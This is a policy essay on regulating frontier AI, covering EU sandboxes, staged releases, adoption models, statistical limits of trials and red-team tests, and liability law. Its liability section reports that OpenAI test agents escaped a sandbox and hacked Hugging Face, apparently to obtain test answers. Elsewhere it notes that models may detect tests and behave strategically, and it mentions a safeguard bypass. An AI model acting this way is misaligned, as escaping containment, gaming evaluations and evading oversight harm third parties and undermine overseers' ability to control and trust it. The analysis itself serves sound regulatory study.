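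Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in real conditions outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan with details including the test's population and length, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. The version of the law published by the law firm Hannes Snellman limits tests to six months, with a possible extension. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved unless national law requires explicit permission, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. A new *Article 60a* lets member states allow similar tests for another group of regulated products, including cars and aircraft.

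These schemes differ from the proposal of Guerreiro and colleagues because sandboxes are voluntary. A developer that is confident in its system can skip them and go straight to the market. The Act does not require a limited release for frontier models either. The developers most likely to volunteer are those that want help with compliance, and they may not be the ones whose optimism worries the regulator.

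There are also few sandboxes so far. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that only Spain had one running in August 2025. Five other countries were setting theirs up, and 16 had not announced any plans. The Spanish sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the authority used the experience to write the compliance guidelines it published in December 2025. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three problems for governments: building capacity, coordinating with each other and attracting companies. Marcelin adds that if some countries supervise more strictly than others, companies may look for the least demanding sandbox.

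As of May 2026, Spain's sandbox was still the only one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The following month, the EU adopted the digital omnibus, which moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into other products (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*). The European Commission's AI Office may now create an EU-wide sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

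The best evidence for sandboxes comes from British finance. The Regulatory Review cites a major study in which companies raised significantly more capital after they entered the UK sandbox than comparable companies outside it. This suggests that sandboxes help young companies find investors, but it doesn't show that they prevent harm, which is what matters for Guerreiro and colleagues' case.

### Project Glasswing

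No law required the best-known limited release of an AI model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but did not offer it to the public. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access to launch partners such as Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

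Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about the risks to society. They regard Glasswing as exactly this kind of trial. The comparison is only partly right, because the first users in their model do harm, while Anthropic chose users who would reduce it by fixing flaws that attackers could otherwise use later. This makes the first stage much less harmful to society than in the model, but it also reveals less about how criminals would use the system.

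The first stage produced some useful information. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time. Checking and repairing flaws had therefore replaced finding them as the main obstacle to safer software. A regulator would want to know this before allowing a wider release.

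The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have installed the repair would help attackers. It also cites outside evidence, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks. But Schneier's complaint exposes a weakness of voluntary trials, because Anthropic decided what to publish about its own product, while the theoretical model assumes that everyone sees the result.

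On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said general release would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed. Within ten days, it had put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release. Anthropic said the American and British governments and several private organisations had helped test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch.

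On June 12, the US government used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. It argued that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find too, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear and fair process set out in law.

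Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and work more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an ad hoc regulatory environment.

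So within a month the United States had limited, withdrawn and approved frontier models without a law designed for the purpose. The episode supports one assumption of the theoretical model, since Anthropic could almost immediately disable an AI model that it hosted itself. But nobody had agreed beforehand which results should lead to withdrawal, so Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the same flaw mattered, and Anthropic could not have known what evidence would satisfy officials.

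### Laws as experiments

Lawmakers know little about which instrument works best for AI. No country has tried a risk tax or strict liability for frontier models, and most comparisons rely on theory or on other industries. This is a reason to treat the law itself as a trial. A legislature can begin with limited deployment, set a date to review the results, or pass a law that expires unless renewed.

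Supporters of sandboxes make part of this argument. The Regulatory Review explains that officials can watch a system in use, see where problems occur and adjust the rules. National authorities must report to the AI Office every year on incidents and lessons learned, which is meant to help the EU revise its rules. An expiry date goes further than a review, because the law lapses unless its supporters persuade the legislature that it is still worth having.

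Legislatures learn most from such experiments when the harms are frequent. Suppose five developers each release one system under a new testing mandate, and nobody knows whether the tests have reduced the chance of a catastrophe to 1% per system or left it at 5%. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is 95% if the tests work and 77% if they don't. A legislature that initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would, after seeing no catastrophe, put the chance that the tests work at only 55%. It would learn more from near misses, failed safeguards and inspections, so the law would have to require companies to report them.

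Comparing American states would not help much either. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so a strict law in one state may make people in other states safer too.

The instruments also produce evidence at different speeds. A disclosure law generates reports in its first year, but a liability law may not lead to a judgment for several years. If the liability law expired after three years, developers might expect to escape damages and take less care. The legislature could prevent this by keeping developers liable for every system they released while the law was in force. Even then, a review after three years would probably favour disclosure, simply because it would have produced more evidence by then.

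### When waiting for evidence becomes delay

The main objection is that a demand for evidence can become an excuse to do nothing. When studies in the 1950s linked smoking with cancer, cigarette companies called for more research. In 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for eight years from regulating passenger safety on private spaceflights, except in response to serious accidents or near misses, so that the industry could gain experience first. Congress has repeatedly extended this "learning period", and in 2024 it moved the end date to 2028. Few paying passengers flew in the early years, and the resulting lack of evidence became a reason to keep waiting.

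Europe's sandboxes show a milder version of the problem. They were supposed to provide evidence for revising the AI Act. Instead, the EU revised the Act when only one country had a sandbox, and gave the others another year to set one up.

The objection is particularly strong for AI because developers hold much of the evidence. A government that demands proof of danger before it requires disclosure may be waiting for information that only disclosure would reveal. It can avoid this by immediately requiring developers to file reports and give independent evaluators access, then deciding on taxes, liability or licences once it knows more. But a legislature may then treat the reports as sufficient and never make those decisions. Fixing in advance which findings would trigger stricter rules would make it harder for the legislature to avoid them.

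Staged release also affects who bears the risk while a system's harm is uncertain. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator responds to uncertainty by limiting the number of users. Half of all trials with 2,500 users are inconclusive, and the regulator then keeps the system off the market because its expected harm still exceeds its benefits. The developer loses money until the question is settled, so it has reason to help settle it. If everyone can use the system until someone proves it harmful, the public bears the risk and the developer profits from the delay. But when release can be reversed and trials have no fixed cost, the model always favors letting at least some people try the system. A legislature that banned all use until someone proved a system safe would also cut off a source of evidence.

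## Whether harm shows itself in time to be reversed

A trial helps only if harm appears while few people are using the system, and if withdrawing the system then stops the harm. Economists who model AI regulation make different assumptions about how society learns of a danger. Some assume that society learns simply as time passes, others that it learns only by using the technology, and others that the developer finds out first and keeps it secret. These assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how fast AI should spread.

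### When time alone brings knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. After a disaster, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to remove language models from teaching even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

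Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year however many sectors have switched, so every quiet year is mildly good news. A sector should switch when

N − O > μλη[O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate, and η is the chance that the sector will be stuck. Damage is d times the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck, which includes the old technology's lost output and the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Sectors with little potential for damage should therefore switch first, and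 the others should follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

Faster growth can justify slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and a sector stuck with the technology suffers that damage forever. If society discounts the future at 4% a year, a loss that grows at 2.6% a year has a total present value of 71 times its first year's amount, compared with 500 times for a loss that grows at 3.8%. Waiting also gives up relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future.

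Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance of a disaster. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology, assuming that no disaster has yet occurred.

| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | Best adoption at 2.6% growth | Best adoption at 3.8% growth |
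|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster technology is slightly ahead at year 20 because it has a bigger advantage over the old one, but after that the fear of being stuck with it slows its adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman put full adoption at about 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one.

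These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumptions. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If sectors were stuck for only ten years, the loss would be far smaller. The growth result also reverses when damage is smaller than the new technology's output. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual.

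Private companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a company bears the square root of the damage multiple, so when the damage to society is five times the company's output, the company bears 2.2 times its output. At 2.6% growth, every sector then switches within about 31 years instead of 43.

A tax can correct this if it differs between sectors. At the start, the right tax is 99% of output in a sector where damage would be five times output, but only 21% where damage would be twice output. After 40 years without harm, the rates fall to 16% and 3%. A single rate can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order in which sectors switch, which depends on the damage companies bear themselves. A social media platform might profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy, so it could be among the first to switch under any uniform tax.

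A temporary ban on the most dangerous sectors can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation, and that combining it with a uniform tax is generally better than either policy alone. They call the ban a regulatory sandbox, but unlike the sandboxes in the EU's AI Act, it involves no trials in the restricted sectors. Those sectors wait until a set date, while the safer ones adopt the technology freely.

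The case for waiting assumes that society will learn about the risks in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early use might teach society more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an earlier version of their paper, argues that this possibility strengthens the case for faster adoption, as does the existence of rival nations with different values.

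### When only use reveals harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society can discover harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods, and society chooses what share of possible uses to allow in the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals that share, so allowing every use is certain to reveal the harm.

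Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If society could learn nothing, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 25%.

If society can reverse adoption, it can use the technology everywhere and withdraw it if it proves harmful. For a chance of harm μ, the expected net benefit is 1 − 4μ in the first period plus 0.9(1 − μ) in the second, because only a safe technology remains in use. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile up to about a 39% chance of harm. At 30%, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. In general, for benefit b, damage d and discount factor δ, the limit is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

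If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is the best choice only up to a 15% chance of harm. Above that, society should begin with part of it. The best first step is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

which is 69% adoption when the chance of harm is 20%. This step has an expected value of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for waiting one period and then adopting everything. Early use makes harm more likely to show, but it also leaves less of the economy free to avoid it. The value of learning is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), which is highest at one-half. The expected profit in the first period raises the best step to 69%. When the chance of harm is above 25%, early use loses money on average and the best step is below one-half. Beyond about 29%, society should not begin at all.

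The January 2024 draft has errors in two printed formulas. The formula for the reversible limit has a mistaken minus sign in its denominator, which would give 61% instead of 39%, and the formula for the first step would give 94% instead of 69%. The corrected figures follow from the draft's own equations. *Economic Policy* published the paper as *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025). The published abstract has the same main conclusion, that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

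The conclusion holds only if harm appears promptly. If full use revealed only half of all harmful technologies before the second period, the reversible limit would fall from 39% to 30%.

Whether to wait also depends on how much people could learn without releasing the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. Suppose adoption is irreversible, the chance of harm is 20%, and society can wait one period while laboratories test the technology. If the tests would catch a harmful technology 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the best partial release. Waiting is better than partial release if the tests would catch at least 47% of harmful technologies. The value of a pause therefore depends on the research done during it, a point that Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* also makes in its summary of Gans's paper.

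Gans thinks laboratories work well for drugs, building materials and other products that behave much the same after release. They are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. Generative AI may discourage students from studying by making their work harder to assess, but it may also eventually give them new ways to learn. A laboratory could easily miss both effects.

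A decision that looked reversible could also become irreversible if the alternatives are abandoned. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, the leading kind of AI may have progressed so far that switching to a safer kind is difficult or impossible. He recommends public funding for a variety of AI designs, including ones that few companies are developing.

### When the developer learns in private

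Both models assume that everyone sees the same evidence. But a developer may discover a danger long before the regulator does, or become confident for reasons the regulator cannot check. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer that learns privately as it scales up a technology, which can mean using more computing power in training or reaching more users. The developer always wants to scale up at least as far as would be best for society, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, so it looks for the policy whose worst-case result is best.

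The solution is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on scale, with no further charge below the limit. The fee equals the developer's expected gain from going to the limit if it learned nothing on the way. Because the developer pays the same fee wherever it stops, the fee does not affect its decision to stop. A developer that discovers a danger will stop for its own sake, and society, which is more cautious, will want it to stop too. A tax that rose with scale could make the developer stop when society would prefer it to continue.

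The limit is meant for a developer that continues when it shouldn't. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. At each stage of development, a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of showing signs of danger, and the worst possible accident becomes ten times as large. After five stages without such signs, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 0.35%. But the worst accident is now 100,000 times as large, so the expected harm is about 3,500 times what it was at the start. A developer that bears little of this harm will mainly notice that the chance of danger keeps falling.

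Koh and Sanguanmoo use "weak optimism" to describe a developer that is confident enough to continue by its own standards, when society would stop if it held the same belief. They show that in the worst case the developer's confidence rises just fast enough to keep it going, and society's losses can grow without bound. A tax proportional to scale does not prevent these losses, because the developer may become confident enough to pay it. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale can prevent them, because it works much like a limit on scale.

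Like any cap, the limit will sometimes stop a developer that has excellent evidence of safety, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator cannot avoid this by offering different charges. The regulator should therefore change the limit only when its own estimate of the danger changes, not just because the developer is confident. A record without disasters is evidence of safety only to the extent that a disaster would probably have become visible by then. A regulator with its own experts and access to test results can raise or lower the limit sooner as the evidence changes.

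This is a very cautious standard. A regulator that understood how developers learn might do better with a less restrictive policy, since it would not have to guard against every possibility.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. Their best policy is a cap on how far a technology may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The developer may scale more slowly to keep its options open. Among the policies that do best in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator will always want to carry out when the time comes. That matters because a developer that expects the regulator to give way may rush ahead or stall to influence the next rule.

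Slower growth also gives people time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new laws. The model can include this by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, which is less likely at larger scales. The closest proposal in Congress to such a speed limit is the SAFE AI Act, which would create a power to restrict how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it.

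They also discuss the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They think this call now seems premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from continued scaling. This argument is reasonable for harms that would have appeared within three years, but much weaker for a rare catastrophe, since a few years without one were likely whether or not the danger was real.

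### What a quiet trial can show

The same difficulty limits staged release. If the chance of harm per user is p, the chance that n users produce no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm after a trial in which no harm occurred. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives the general form of the bound, log(1/α)/n, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

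| Users with no harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a one-in-a-million harm would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 in 830 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 95% |

A regulator cannot rule out a one-in-a-million harm just because 10,000 people have used a system without incident. If it thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a flaw that causes harm at that rate, it should still put the chance at 19.8% afterwards. Among 100 million users, such a flaw would cause about 100 cases. That may be tolerable if each case is a small financial loss, but not if a single case could start a pandemic.

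This is a serious problem for the two-stage approval model of Guerreiro and colleagues. In the earlier example, a trial of 10,000 users was certain to reveal how harmful the system was. But a trial would need 3 million users to have a 95% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million harm. That is three times the number of households in the example, so even releasing the system to everyone might not reveal the harm.

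The bound is less discouraging if the danger depends on the number of requests rather than the number of people. If 10,000 users each make 1,000 requests, the trial contains 10 million chances for something to go wrong. But those requests are not independent, because each person tends to ask for similar things. Even 10 million requests from office workers may provide no evidence about what a criminal could do.

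Testing before release faces the same limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers adversarial tests like those the AI Act requires. If harm is rarer than a certain rate, which depends on the standard of evidence and the maximum number of tests, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Counting borderline answers as failures can help, because they are common enough for a feasible test to detect.

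Near misses can help a trial in the same way. If a disaster strikes one user in a million but a recognisable near miss affects one in a thousand, a trial with 10,000 users will produce about ten near misses. But the regulator then has to know how often a near miss becomes a disaster, a weakness this approach shares with punitive damages for warning accidents.

Researchers can also break a rare failure into more common steps. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes using a series of nested events, each closer to failure than the last, to estimate how often a chatbot with mostly harmless users and a few attackers will break its safety rules. If a failure requires three steps and each follows the previous one 1% of the time, its probability is one in a million, but a few thousand trials can measure each step. The trials for each step must start from cases that reached the previous step. Testing the steps separately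 can mislead, since the failures may be related. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that when a system fails only if every component fails, and nothing is known about how those failures are related, testing the components separately has no advantage over testing the whole system.

More tests may not help if an AI model can tell when it is being tested. A model that follows one strategy whenever it detects a test will keep showing testers that strategy. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, this limits how much evidence any combination of such tests can provide.

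### Published weights, closed laboratories and large crowds

Nobody can recall published model weights, so Gans's remedy of a partial first step is not available for them. In the example with a 20% chance of harm, publishing at once is worth 0.38. The developer could instead offer the model through its own servers for the first period and publish the weights only if no harm appeared. That would be worth 0.92 if the first period always revealed harm, and 0.65 if it did so half the time. In the latter case, publishing at once would be better only if it brought more than 0.27 in extra benefits, for example by letting outside researchers study and adapt the model sooner.

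A developer that keeps a model on its own servers learns less about what people would do with it after removing its safeguards. The developer can learn some of this by letting trusted testers use a version without safeguards.

Withdrawing a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, does not recover stolen data or delete malicious software that users have already written. If a thief has copied the weights, the thief can also keep using the model. A regulator that relies on reversibility therefore has to consider what people can take from a system as well as whether the developer can turn it off.

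A cap on users does not limit harm that arises before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal evaluation. Koh and Sanguanmoo's approach still applies, because their limit can cover the scale of training. A regulator could also limit how many agents a company runs at once or their access to the internet, and relax the limits as evidence accumulates. Because these harms begin in the laboratory, keeping a system there longer is not necessarily the cautious choice.

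Some harms appear only when many people use a system. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, a random trial of 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of including none. Attackers are even less likely to join a trial that checks its users, and they may not bother with a system until it is popular. Testers therefore have to imitate attackers, and may not think of the same attacks.

Other harms depend on how many people in the same place use the system. A trial with 2,500 students scattered across a country would reveal little about what happens to exams when a whole class uses AI. Giving access to every student in a few schools would reveal more with the same number of users. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. Experiments meant to detect social effects should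 cover whole communities.

### Which model fits which risk

A record of past harms could show which assumption is closest to the truth. For each harm, regulators would need to know who discovered it, how many people were using the system at the time and how long the system had been available. If researchers keep finding problems while the number of users stays the same, that fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time and study reveal harms. If discoveries follow the number of users, Gans's model fits better. Time since release and the number of users usually rise together, so regulators would have to compare systems or countries where adoption happened at different speeds.

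An inspector could use company records to check whether developers learn of dangers before the regulator does. The inspector would compare the date when employees identified a danger with the date when the regulator heard of it. A long gap would support Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard limit. So would evidence that a developer kept lowering its own risk estimates only because no harm had occurred, without running new tests.

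Whether harm can be reversed needs to be tested separately. A school district could remove an AI tool for a term and see whether students' results recover. A hospital could check whether its staff can still work safely without its AI system.

| Risk | Likely way of learning | Evidence that would show this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for biological weapons | Laboratory tests | Users often obtain dangerous help that testers missed |
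| Effects on education and jobs | Widespread use | Small studies accurately predict what happens after wide adoption |
| Fraud by users | Use, with reports from victims | Testers find most methods before criminals do |
| An AI system escaping control | Private discovery by the developer | Outside inspectors find the warning signs as early as employees do |

These classifications are provisional, and a risk can move from one row to another. For example, testers may learn enough from real fraud to catch new methods before release. The rarest catastrophes will never provide enough cases to classify them by counting, so regulators will have to rely on near misses and on an understanding of how the system could fail. The less they have of either, the less a trial without visible harm should reassure them.

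## Whether damages reach the developer: proof, assets and insurance

Liability doesn't require the state to discover a danger in advance, but it deters a developer only if victims would win their case and collect the money. In the worked example, the tests cost $100 million and lower the chance of an accident by four percentage points. They are worth the cost to the developer only if it expects to pay at least $2.5 billion after an accident, since 4% of $2.5 billion is $100 million. Even a developer that could pay the full $10 billion in damages will skip the tests if victims have less than a one-in-four chance of winning.

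### What a victim must prove

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. Much can remain uncertain even when everyone agrees whose system was responsible, as the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face shows.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of experimental models when its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's platform. California's complaint alleges that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

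The first uncertainty is whether the developer owes the victim a duty of care. A company generally must take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Courts are more reluctant to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss, partly because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. A company that is hacked may lose only money and staff time. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, presumably including hacking.

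To prove breach, the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that OpenAI failed to take. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames poor security practices and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A non-profit law group that sued in September alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If proved, that knowledge would be strong evidence of carelessness.

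Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied to California that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find a whole industry careless. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and added monitoring, but California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using such later improvements to prove negligence.

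To recover damages, a victim must identify the developer whose AI caused the harm and prove that it did. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems, so a victim of that breach would not have to prove this. But according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A victim with less security expertise might never have learned whom to sue.

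The victim must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. If better monitoring would have stopped the agents after one day, for example, OpenAI's failure to monitor them better would have caused only the losses from the remaining day and a half. The victim would have to separate those losses from the first day's.

Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's own records. Hugging Face asked for complete traces of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had not agreed by late July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A court can order a company to hand over its logs only if the company has kept them. Park reports that fifteen Republican state attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence.

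*Liability regimes in the age of AI* explains that causation is harder to prove when a system acts without supervision, because it is difficult to connect the damage to something a person did or failed to do. The evidence then has to focus on how the system itself behaved. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this focus is a mistake in the Hugging Face case, because talk of "rogue" agents hides managers' decisions and risks giving the company a defence. Negligence law supports the paper on this point, since a court would examine what care the company took when it designed the test, set the agents' access and watched the results.

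English law also looks for a responsible person or company. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms. Pinsent Masons explains that the statement starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, so an AI system cannot itself be liable.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove breach. Porcaro and Weil would both impose it by applying the existing American rule for unusually dangerous activities to advanced AI. Hugging Face would still have to prove causation and a legally recognised loss.

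Another approach treats some AI failures as product malfunctions. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) would ask whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expected, given the developer's warnings. Under this test, a developer would not have to pay for every harm its safeguards fail to stop. But the test suits customers better than outsiders, who never saw the warnings and did not choose the product.

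### California's suit

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. He avoids some of these difficulties because he is not seeking damages on Hugging Face's behalf. He is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old doctrine that governments have used against polluters and opioid companies.

| Claim | What California must show | What is unsettled |
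|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Whether the law covers internal tests, and how to count violations |
| Public nuisance | Interference with rights shared by a community or many people | Whether a break-in at one company, or the risk of a worse one, is enough |

The claim that OpenAI misled the public may be the easiest to prove because it depends less on technical questions. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state would still have to connect that difference to a misleading statement OpenAI made about its safety practices.

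California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and courts decide case by case what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a trivial $400,000 in total. If it instead counted one violation for each of 10 million misled users, they would owe $50 billion, which could ruin them.

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. An internal test earns no revenue, so the state would have to show that OpenAI gained customers or saved money by breaking the law. Unlike damages, which are meant to equal the harm, the penalties and surrendered profits could be larger or smaller.

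A court order could matter more than damages. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices. An order specifying how to isolate and monitor tests would work like direct regulation, except that a judge would write it after an accident and it would bind only one company. The non-profit's suit also asks the court to prevent another attack. OpenAI says that suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

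Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, and its chief executive instead asked the company for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A voluntary payment on that scale would also give developers a reason to be careful, but a victim that has ruled out a lawsuit has less bargaining power.

Florida's suit over ChatGPT takes a more conventional approach. Its ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Product law fits better there because people were using a product on the market. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

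### Dividing the blame

OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no separate deployer or user could share the blame. Most commercial systems involve a developer, a deployer and a user. In Weil's phishing example, the developer built the underlying model, the deployer supplied the agent and the user asked for a profitable business. Each could argue that another should have prevented the fraud.

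The best division of liability between developers and operators depends partly on who can still reduce the risk. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two kinds of liability when a system makes things up. It finds that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. Making a hospital pay for a model's mistakes, for example, will not lead it to catch more of them if it cannot recognise them. The paper also finds that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

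*Liability for robots II* proposes manufacturer residual liability, under which operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen although nobody was negligent. In the phishing example, a user who ignored obvious signs of fraud would pay, but the developer would pay if the agent deceived a careful user. The developer would therefore have a reason to fix faults that nobody else could detect. The court would still have to judge how careful everyone else was.

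Courts can make an AI system's provider pay only for its own errors if records show what caused the harm. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* considers an AI system that acts as a doctor. If a patient gets worse, the system may have made a mistake, the patient may have ignored its instructions, or the disease may have progressed on its own. If the records don't distinguish these causes, damages that push the provider to take care also protect patients from the consequences of ignoring medical advice.

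One party may also be unable to pay its share. Suppose victims lose $10 million, and a court assigns 30% of the blame to the developer and 70% to a deployer with only $1 million. If each owes only its own share, the victims collect $3 million from the developer and $1 million from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, they can claim the whole loss from either, so the developer pays the $6 million the deployer can't, as well as its own $3 million.

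Joint and several liability would give developers a reason to check which companies use their models and whether those companies carry insurance. But it might also lead developers to refuse to serve even careful small businesses.

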